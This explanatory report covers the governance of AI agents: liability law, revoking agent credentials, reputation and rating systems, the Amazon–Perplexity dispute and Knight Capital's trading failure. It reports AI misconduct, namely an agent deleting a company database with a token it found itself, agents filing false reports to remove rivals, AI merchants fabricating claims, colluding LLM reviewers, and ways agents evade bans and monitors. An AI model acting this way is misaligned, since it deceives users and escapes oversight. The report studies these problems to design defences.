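The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes a defect extremely hard to prove, a court can presume one once the victim has shown that it is likely.

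But the directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for business. A person whose family photos an agent deleted might have a claim, but a company in PocketOS's position would not, nor would an operator whose assistant had overpaid a supplier. Such businesses have to rely on national law, their contracts, and any deposit or insurance they arranged beforehand.

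## Can an agent be shut out if it can return under a new name?

A business that can't collect damages from an agent's operator can still refuse to deal with the agent again. Exclusion works even if the operator owns nothing and the agent doesn't care about losing access. It takes four main forms:

| Form | Who does it | What it stops | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential | Whoever issued the key or login | Any use of that credential | Other credentials the agent holds |
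| Closing an account | The bank, shop or platform | All business under that name | A new account |
| Blocking at a website | The site's owner | Visits the site recognises as the agent's | Visits that look like a person's |
| Withdrawing a model | The developer | Every agent that relies on the developer to run the model | A different model, or a copy of the same one |

### How long revocation takes

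Suppose the user revokes the payment assistant's access at 14:00. In a typical system, revocation then goes like this:

1. The service that issued the assistant's credentials marks them as revoked.
2. Any service that checks with the issuer on every request refuses the assistant's next one.
3. Other services accept a signed pass without checking. If the assistant got its pass at 13:50 and it is valid for an hour, these services keep accepting it until 14:50.
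4. At 14:50 the assistant asks for a new pass, and the issuer refuses.

An assistant that makes one transfer a minute could make 50 more after the user revokes its access if its pass has 50 minutes left and the service doesn't check with the issuer. Services skip this check because it slows every request, and because they would all stop working if the issuer's server failed. Five-minute passes would limit the delay to five minutes, but the assistant would have to renew its pass twelve times an hour. Other systems distribute lists of revoked credentials, but a service with an old list will accept a credential that the issuer has since revoked.

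To enforce Ray's revocation rule, the gate has to look up the assistant's status before every tool call. The operator also has to find every credential the assistant can use. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found by itself. If an agent has delegated work, the agents helping it may have their own credentials.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse further requests, but this stops every agent that depends on those requests, including agents run by innocent operators. The operator responsible for the harm can often switch to another company's model and keep the same tools and accounts.

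Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can take down its download page, but it can't delete other people's copies, and those people can share the weights or retrain the model to remove safeguards. Changing the licence may give the developer a legal claim against some users, if it can find them, but it doesn't stop the model from running.

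Keeping the weights private may not always be enough to shut an agent out. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns, citing Anthropic research from October 2026, that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a datacentre. A developer could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

### Starting again under a new name

Closing an account achieves little if the agent or its operator can open another one for a dollar. One operator can also run many accounts at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If a marketplace limits each newcomer to one $50 job until it has a good record, an operator with 200 names could still take $10,000. The operator could also build good records under several names and keep them as spares, or have its accounts inflate one another's ratings.

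*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs, can each cooperate or cheat, and can take a new name for free. If people fully trusted newcomers, a cheat could change names after cheating and be trusted again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation.

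Honest newcomers have to pay the dues too. Suppose established agents earn $100 a job, but a newcomer earns only $60 for each of its first ten jobs. A cheat who changes names gives up $400 again, so a theft of less than $400 isn't worthwhile. But every honest newcomer also gives up $400, because nobody can tell it apart from a returning cheat. To deter a $4,000 theft, the dues would have to be ten times as high.

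### When cheating pays

Suppose an established agent earns $100 a week and would need ten weeks to rebuild its business under a new name. If it earned nothing during those weeks, cheating would cost it about $1,000, so it would gain by cheating whenever it could take more than $1,000. If its income recovered steadily over the ten weeks, it would lose only about $500. If it had a spare name with a good record, it would lose almost nothing.

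*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice more fully. An agent's reputation has a level, which is its average rating, and a maturity, which measures how much recent evidence supports that rating. Both range from 0 to 1. Clients entrust more money to an agent when both are higher, and nothing when either is zero. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee or seize part of the money and start again with a poor reputation. It picks whichever is worth more in the long run, giving less weight to income that arrives later.

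A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. In the paper's standard settings, an honest agent earns 6% of the money it handles and a dishonest one can seize 70%. Suppose a restart also costs $150, and the agent values each week's income at 90% of the week before. Ignoring the little it would earn after restarting, the choice looks like this:

| Money handled per week | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
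|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $700 − $150 = $550 |
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,400 − $150 = $1,250 |

The agent stays honest while its business is small and cheats once the business has grown. A higher restart cost only delays the cheating. If restarting costs $300, the agent stays honest until it handles more than $3,000 a week.

Patience makes a bigger difference. If the agent values each week's income at 95% of the week before, staying honest is worth $1,200 when it handles $1,000 a week, and the gap widens as its business grows. An operator that expects to stay in business for years is probably patient enough for reputation to work, but one that expects to shut down next month may not be.

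Gatta and colleagues also compared an agent that keeps its damaged name after cheating with one that has to start over. Keeping the name usually makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the agent's level and maturity are both 0.9, and the latest feedback counts for a tenth of its rating. One theft would then lower its business, by the paper's formulas, by about 5% if it kept its name and about 99% if it had to start over.

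New names that are easy to get can still do harm. An agent that is free to choose will use whichever name is worth more, old or new, so the option to change names can never make cheating less attractive. The result supports closing a proven thief's account rather than treating the theft as one bad review among many.

A stake also changes the comparison. Suppose the agent that handles $1,000 a week has to post 30% of that, or $300. Cheating is now worth only $250, because the agent loses the stake and pays $150 to restart. If locking up the stake costs 3% of its value a week, the agent's weekly income falls from $60 to $51, and staying honest is worth $510. In the paper's simulations with these settings, cheating never paid when the stake was large enough.

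This protection reduces what honest agents earn from each extra dollar of business. They then have less reason to improve their reputations, so they spend less on the quality of their work, which also harms their clients. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never raises the quality an honest agent chooses and can lower it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

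The model uses no data from real markets. It assumes that cheating always has consequences, that the agent weighs its future income correctly, and that the agent has no spare names. The assumption about future income, like Becker's, fits a company better than a language model. Relaxing the other two would make cheating more attractive, so the model probably overstates how well reputation works.

### Making identity stick

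A ban lasts only if a new identity costs more than the agent could gain by using it. Operators and platforms have several ways to raise that cost:

| Method | What a banned operator needs to return | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Platform verifies the operator | New business papers or payment details | The platform holds sensitive data |
| Public registry of agents | A new entry with no record | The registry may not know who is behind an entry |
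| Entry fee | Another fee | It keeps out honest people with little money |
| Credential tied to a legal person | Another person's or company's credential | It threatens privacy |

ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, is a public registry with three parts, according to Gatta and colleagues. The identity registry gives each agent a unique token linked to a description of its abilities and to the blockchain address that controls it. The reputation registry lets clients attach feedback to that identity, and the validation registry can hold other evidence, such as proof of what software an agent ran. ERC-8004 doesn't set a formula for turning feedback into a score, so each marketplace can use its own.

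The registry makes it easier to follow an agent that keeps its name, but it helps much less with one that abandons its name, because anyone can register another and nothing ties the token to a verified person or company. Tokens of this type can also be transferred, so a dishonest operator could buy a name with a good record instead of earning that record.

An entry fee deters cheats from returning under new names if it is higher than what a newcomer can steal. In the marketplace where newcomers get $50 jobs, a cheat would lose $10 on each false identity if the fee were $60. Friedman and Resnick found that a fee lets people trust newcomers immediately, but it also excludes anyone who expects to earn less than the fee. A deposit is easier on honest newcomers, who eventually get it back, but they still have to find the money first.

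*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering every AI agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or organisations. The paper argues that today's technical standards can show that someone authorised an agent to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Such a register would help with damages as well as exclusion. However, if an agent's credential belongs to a company, anyone who can cheaply set up a new company can return with a clean record, unless the register also names the company's owners.

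Registration also has drawbacks for people who have done nothing wrong. If every agent carries its user's legal identity, shops can combine records of what the user reads and buys, and a thief who breaks into the register can learn who runs which agent. Someone might reasonably want to use an agent to look up a medical condition or contact a journalist without giving their name.

Friedman and Resnick describe a way to make names permanent without revealing who holds them. An authority checks a person's identity and then signs one name for that person to use in a particular market. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. Each person can have only one name in that market, but neither the market nor the authority can connect a name to a person. A ban would therefore last, though a victim couldn't identify anyone to sue. People could also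 sell or lend their names, and someone banned by mistake could never start again.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user who is logged in. Amazon wants to keep the assistant out of its store. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop using agents in the store unless the two companies reached terms, but had later reversed its position.

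Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. The string from Perplexity's Comet browser did not reveal that an AI agent was active, so Amazon had trouble distinguishing the agent from a customer. Amazon introduced a technical block on 19 August 2025. In its complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that Perplexity evaded the block within 24 hours by updating its software. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to get around a block.

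Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California computer-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August.

The federal law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) concluded for the appeals court that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The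 ruling covers only these facts. It doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and it leaves Amazon free to restrict agents through its contracts with customers.

Each side has a reasonable case. Perplexity says Amazon wants to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising, and Amazon offers its own AI shopping tools. If a dominant shop can ban any agent it dislikes, customers may lose a tool that compares prices for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

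Amazon argues that an outside company should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also warns that the assistant might choose worse prices or create security risks, but Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's argument for openness is stronger, because a shop can't investigate or exclude a harmful agent that passes for a customer. But a shop that bans every agent that identifies itself gives agents a reason to hide what they are. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would probably work better if shops also had to give a reason for excluding them.

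Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

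Amazon had started blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users now see a message saying that an unauthorised agent has breached the conditions they agreed to as Amazon customers. Amazon could in principle close the accounts of customers who keep using such agents, but it would lose their business. Blocking only the agent avoids that loss, but it works only if Amazon can recognise the agent, and Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself.

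## Can ratings and reports by other agents keep agents honest?

Amazon can ban an agent from its store because it controls the store. In a more open market nobody has that power, but participants can warn one another. Someone who has dealt with an agent rates its conduct, a rating system combines many ratings into a score, and others use the score to decide whom to deal with and on what terms.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent does 50 jobs a month at $100 each. It invents a figure, the client notices and leaves a bad review, and the agent gets five fewer jobs a month for four months. The operator loses $2,000 in revenue without any court or deposit being involved, so the operator has a reason to fix the agent. Even if the operator does nothing, the review protects other clients who read it and hire a different agent.

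A reputation score is useful only if clients can recognise bad work, report it honestly and apply the score to similar jobs. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a rating system that keeps separate records for different tasks, so that an agent's skill at debugging doesn't count as evidence that it can audit security.

### Ratings in human markets

Human traders often have reasons not to rate honestly, such as fear of retaliation. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) used eBay data and laboratory experiments to show that traders' habit of answering good ratings with good ones and bad ratings with bad ones distorts the ratings and reduces trust.

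Scores also inflate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online market for freelance work, where the share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The researchers compared the stars with the tone of the written comments and estimated that more than half of the rise came from clients lowering their standards. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28% still gave that worker four or more stars in public. When the platform began publishing batches of the private scores, these scores started to rise too.

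Sellers can also buy good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that a wide range of products on Amazon had fake reviews bought through private Facebook groups. Ratings rose only briefly, but the same researchers write in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

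Fake ratings are even easier to produce on ERC-8004, the public registry where clients can attach feedback to an agent's blockchain identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 155,000 ratings posted on three blockchains up to May 2026. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

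The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary takes a plain average. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one extra perfect score to pass an average of 90. On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, leaving a rating typically costs $0.0027.

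Xiong and colleagues also traced the source of the first funds in each reviewer's account. On Base, 91% of reviewers belonged to groups with a common source, and removing their ratings would leave 87% of rated agents with none. Some of these reviewers may be genuine, since accounts with a common source can have different owners, as when a company funds accounts for many customers. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, and using the median instead of the average. With the median, an attacker would need to supply about half of an agent's ratings to control its score.

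### False reports as a weapon

Some platforms go further than ratings and let agents report one another for breaking the rules. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments:

- **Social media:** each agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
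- **Chatbots:** two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The rules forbid harmful content and require accuracy.
- **Fishing:** agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and everyone loses if they catch too many. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. To create the bad agents, the researchers trained a model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers trained the good agents on sound advice and secure code. In other runs, they created the bad agents with prompts instead of training.

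Every agent knew the rules and could report any other agent. Under the simplest mechanism, one report removed the reported agent for the rest of the run. Runs lasted up to 15 rounds.

The trained bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones. On social media and in the chatbot contest, they also filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In these two environments, the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. A repeat of the experiment with a different model showed the same pattern.

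On the lake, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain that removing any competitor on social media leaves more votes for everyone else, whether or not the competitor broke a rule, but an agent that overfishes harms whoever reports it, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting real offenders. This explanation is plausible, but the environments also differ in other ways, and it didn't hold for bad agents that the researchers had prompted to win at all costs. Those agents filed so many false reports on the lake that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

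### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

1. **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. **Checked** has a very small language model read the target's recent actions, and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. False reporters lose nothing and can try again in the next round.
3. **Backfire** adds a penalty to Checked by removing the reporter if the model rejects the report. An honest agent that makes one mistake gets the same treatment as a habitual liar.
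4. **RepVote** gives each reporter a reliability score and checks a target only when the reports against it carry enough weight.
5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each further false report lowers the reporter's score by more.

Under RepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has this score:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

A newcomer starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the mechanism checks the target once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a worse record needs others to report the target too. After the check, the mechanism updates the reliability of everyone who reported the target and resets the target's suspicion score to zero.

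EscRepVote replaces f with a penalty that grows:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The main experiments use k = 3, so the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

An agent that has filed two valid reports and two false ones has a reliability of 4/7 (0.57) under RepVote and 4/14 (0.29) under EscRepVote. Two agents with this record could together trigger a check under RepVote, but EscRepVote would require three. To get back to a reliability of 2/3, the agent would need a total of 4 valid reports under RepVote and 18 under EscRepVote.

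The escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from using valid reports to earn credit for false ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep its reliability at 2/3 forever, so 100 of its first 300 reports could be false. Under EscRepVote, at most 9 of an agent's first 300 reports could be false.

However, EscRepVote eventually ignores honest reporters too. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reliability drops to 0.54 after 200 reports and keeps falling towards zero as it files more. Few agents would notice this in 15 rounds, but a platform that runs for years would have to let old rejections expire.

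These scores measure only whether an agent reports accurately. An agent could advertise dishonestly and still report accurately on its rivals. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that rates an agent's work separately from the credibility of its reports, and compares each second-hand report with what the recipient already believes.

### How the mechanisms compared

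The table gives each mechanism's score for removing agents that broke the rules while keeping those that didn't. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The "aggressive" agents were prompted to win at all costs, the "hinted" ones were also given a hint about using reports to remove rivals, and the "instructed" ones were directly ordered to do so.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
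|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media | Aggressive | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media | Hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media | Instructed | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Aggressive | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
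| Chatbots | Hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Instructed | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Aggressive | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Instructed | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism won in all 12 settings, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 and missed second place by 0.01 in the other. Backfire won five settings, all with agents that had been given a hint or an order to misuse reports, because those agents got themselves removed. But it did worse than chance in the chatbot contest with trained bad agents. EscRepVote is therefore the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face. It also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

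Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt tried other values of k, with four runs each, EscRepVote's score against aggressive chatbots was 4.4 at k = 1, 3.1 at k = 3, 6.6 at k = 5 and 3.6 at k = 7. They attribute isolated peaks like the one at k = 5 to variation between runs.

The simulations also had only two types of agent, and neither type changed during a run. Real agents may influence one another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that one agent's admission of cheating could lead others to cheat more, while one honest agent could make them cheat less. In the simulations, a removed agent also could not return under a new name, which would have restored its reliability to 2/3.

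Another model, GPT-5 mini, labeled which agents had broken the rules, and those labels determined which reports counted as false. The labels matched a stronger model's for about 81% to 89% of agents, but missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the stronger model found. Some of the "false" reports were therefore probably true. The bad agents also didn't try to mislead the small model that checked reports, although Ray's experiments showed that a short note can mislead an automated judge.

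### Penalties based on complaints

Sometimes a platform can't check a report. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied AI merchants that write product listings and may invent features, for example by calling a product "fully waterproof". Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model.

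In the simulated market, the platform doesn't know which claims are true. It knows only how many buyers complain, and some misled buyers stay silent while some satisfied ones complain by mistake. The researchers' rule, called CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation by:

c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ)

Here c sets the overall severity, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and τ is the complaint rate below which the merchant loses nothing.

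Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform sets the penalty threshold τ at 7.5%. An honest merchant with a 5% complaint rate is not penalized, while one with a 17.5% rate is penalized for the 10 percentage points above τ. The platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints if enough merchants are nearly honest.

The term λr makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations. Buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so each complaint probably represents more deception. With λ = 3.6, roughly the value in the experiments, the penalty for the same complaints is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation. But the platform can't observe how much less closely buyers look, so it has to assume a value for λ.

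Yang and colleagues compared CARP with several alternatives, including CUSUM, a standard method for detecting change. In each round, CUSUM adds any complaints above a small allowance to a running total, and it penalises the merchant once the total passes a threshold. Honest merchants kept 96% of their sales under CUSUM and 100% under CARP. CARP also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest merchants with each of the four models tested.

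The researchers then told merchants to fabricate as much as they could without triggering a penalty. The merchants misjudged the limit and misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP. They misled 52% to 71% under CUSUM, because they could keep selling between alarms.

A perfectly calculating merchant would keep its complaint rate exactly at τ, the rate the platform forgives, and never be penalized. The calculated share of buyers it would mislead is 2.3% under normal conditions, 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints quadruple to 20%. CARP stops working when the share of misled buyers who complain is no higher than τ. If both are 30%, for example, a merchant can lie to every buyer without penalty.

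CARP reduced dishonest merchants' sales, but the penalty alone barely changed how much they fabricated. Fabrication fell only when, after a merchant's reputation dropped, software also added a note telling it to reconsider its behavior. Every merchant in the comparison of penalty rules received this note. An operator that profits from fabrication could filter out the note, so CARP would probably do less well in a real market. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competing for popularity chose harmful content more often after a removal than after a clean round, but this may only be because the worst agents had the most posts removed.

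### Choosing who rates whom

Yang and colleagues treated mistaken complaints as random noise, but Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest that rivals would file false complaints on purpose. An honest merchant with 200 buyers and a 5% complaint rate would get 10 complaints. If the platform forgives up to 15, a rival needs only six fake complaints to trigger a penalty. Agents have a reason to misuse any mechanism that can hurt a competitor, so designers need to test it against agents that try to do so.

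To help settle disputes, many online markets let traders withdraw a bad rating once the other side has made amends. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that, in laboratory markets, this option led people to distort their ratings strategically and made them less trusting and less trustworthy.

One defence is to stop agents from choosing whom they rate. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated academic conferences where the reviewers were also competing authors, and some formed rings that gave top scores to one another's papers. If a conference picks four reviewers at random from a pool of 10,000, a paper by a member of a 20-person ring has under a 0.8% chance of being reviewed by at least one of the other 19 members. Under random assignment, collusion got only 0.24% of the ring's papers accepted.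 When reviewers could ask for particular papers and the conference granted 30% of allies' requests, collusion got 71% accepted.

These results come from a numerical model, but Li and colleagues also ran smaller conferences with language models as reviewers. Ring members using a DeepSeek model marked down outsiders' papers 75% of the times they had the chance, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. With a Qwen model, the figures were 30% and 13%. Part of the gap remained when the researchers told ring members to care only about their own papers.

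Assigning reviewers at random works only if an outsider can judge the work. A randomly chosen agent could check a public advertisement against the platform's rules, but it couldn't tell whether a bookkeeping agent had invented an invoice unless the client shared its records.

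## What have financial markets learned from policing automated traders?

Stock markets use nearly all of these mechanisms on programs that send orders faster than anyone can read them. Brokers block bad orders, exchanges pause trading and sometimes cancel trades, and regulators record orders and punish people who break the rules. Most of these programs follow fixed instructions instead of running on a language model, but they raise the same problem of speed as AI agents. In 2012, a faulty program tested most of these mechanisms in one morning.

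### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that penalised the firm.

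The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares traded, so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked. In 2012 it wrote new code to replace the old function and reused the signal that had switched the old one on. The failure then went like this:

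1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error that named the old function. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.
3. When trading began, the eighth server received orders carrying the reused signal and ran the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending new orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.
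4. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.
5. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too.
6. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders. From 212 customer orders, SMARS had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

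Prevention failed first. Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The internal account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

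Monitoring also failed, although the information was available. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The main monitoring screen showed positions but not their limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The attempt to revert the software in step 5 then made matters worse, because the earlier version was the dangerous one.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in what it described as its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013). The fine was less than 3% of the $460 million trading loss. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a strong reason to prevent the fault, so a larger fine would probably have made little difference. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data in the live market.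 It fixed that system but did not consider whether others had similar weaknesses.

The rest of the order may have been more useful than the fine. Knight had to pay an independent consultant to examine its software and controls, and had to carry out the consultant's recommendations. It couldn't dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, and the consultant couldn't take other work from Knight until two years after the job ended. By comparison, the investigators who examined the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout.

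### Limits before an order and a switch to stop it

The rule that Knight broke is the market access rule, number 15c3-5. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection, as the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains. Such a broker needs controls that do three things:

- reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, for each customer and for the whole firm
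- reject orders that look like mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones
- ensure that trading complies with other regulations

The capital limit works like the payment assistant's cap. The rule also requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of these controls, so a customer can't switch them off. This is a legal version of the requirement that an agent be unable to alter its gate.

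The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. A regulator can require controls, but someone still has to test whether they would stop a malfunction. Knight's compliance staff had judged the firm's controls adequate after a review that mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a statement saying only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the difference.

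The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, set three standards, none of which Knight met on the morning it failed. A firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must also raise alerts within five seconds.

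A kill switch doesn't undo trades a program has already made, and stopping the program halfway can also cause a loss. Suppose a program buys shares in London and is about to sell the same number in New York to cancel out the risk. If someone stops it between the two trades, the firm is left with shares it never meant to hold. Similarly, if someone stops an AI assistant after it has cancelled a hotel booking but before it has made the new one, the user is left without a room.

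### Do trading halts calm a market?

Brokers' limits apply to one firm at a time, so exchanges use price bands and trading halts to stop a fall that involves many firms. In the US, the price band for a large company's shares is normally 5% above and below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the shares below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halts it again at 13%, and closes it for the day at 20%.

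A pause in trading gives people time to find out whether a price reflects news or a faulty program. But it could also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model that traders who fear a halt may sell early, while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the early sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt.

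The evidence for this effect is mixed. A 2003 study by Cho and colleagues examined the Taiwan Stock Exchange at a time when shares could move at most 7% a day. It found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and regulators then suspended the rule. The two limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. However, Chinese share prices were already falling, so the episode doesn't prove that the halts caused the rush.

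In March 2020, as the Covid pandemic began, the US market hit its 7% limit on four days but never reached the next limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect and concluded that the halts had helped calm the market. The group was assessing its own industry's rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the spacing of the limits matters.

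A magnet effect could also arise among AI agents that share a limit. Suppose 20 purchasing agents draw on one daily budget of $10,000, and a gate stops all of them when the money runs out. An agent that learns only $1,000 is left has a reason to buy immediately, even if waiting would get a better price. Giving each agent its own limit would remove this reason.

### Why exchanges cancel so few trades

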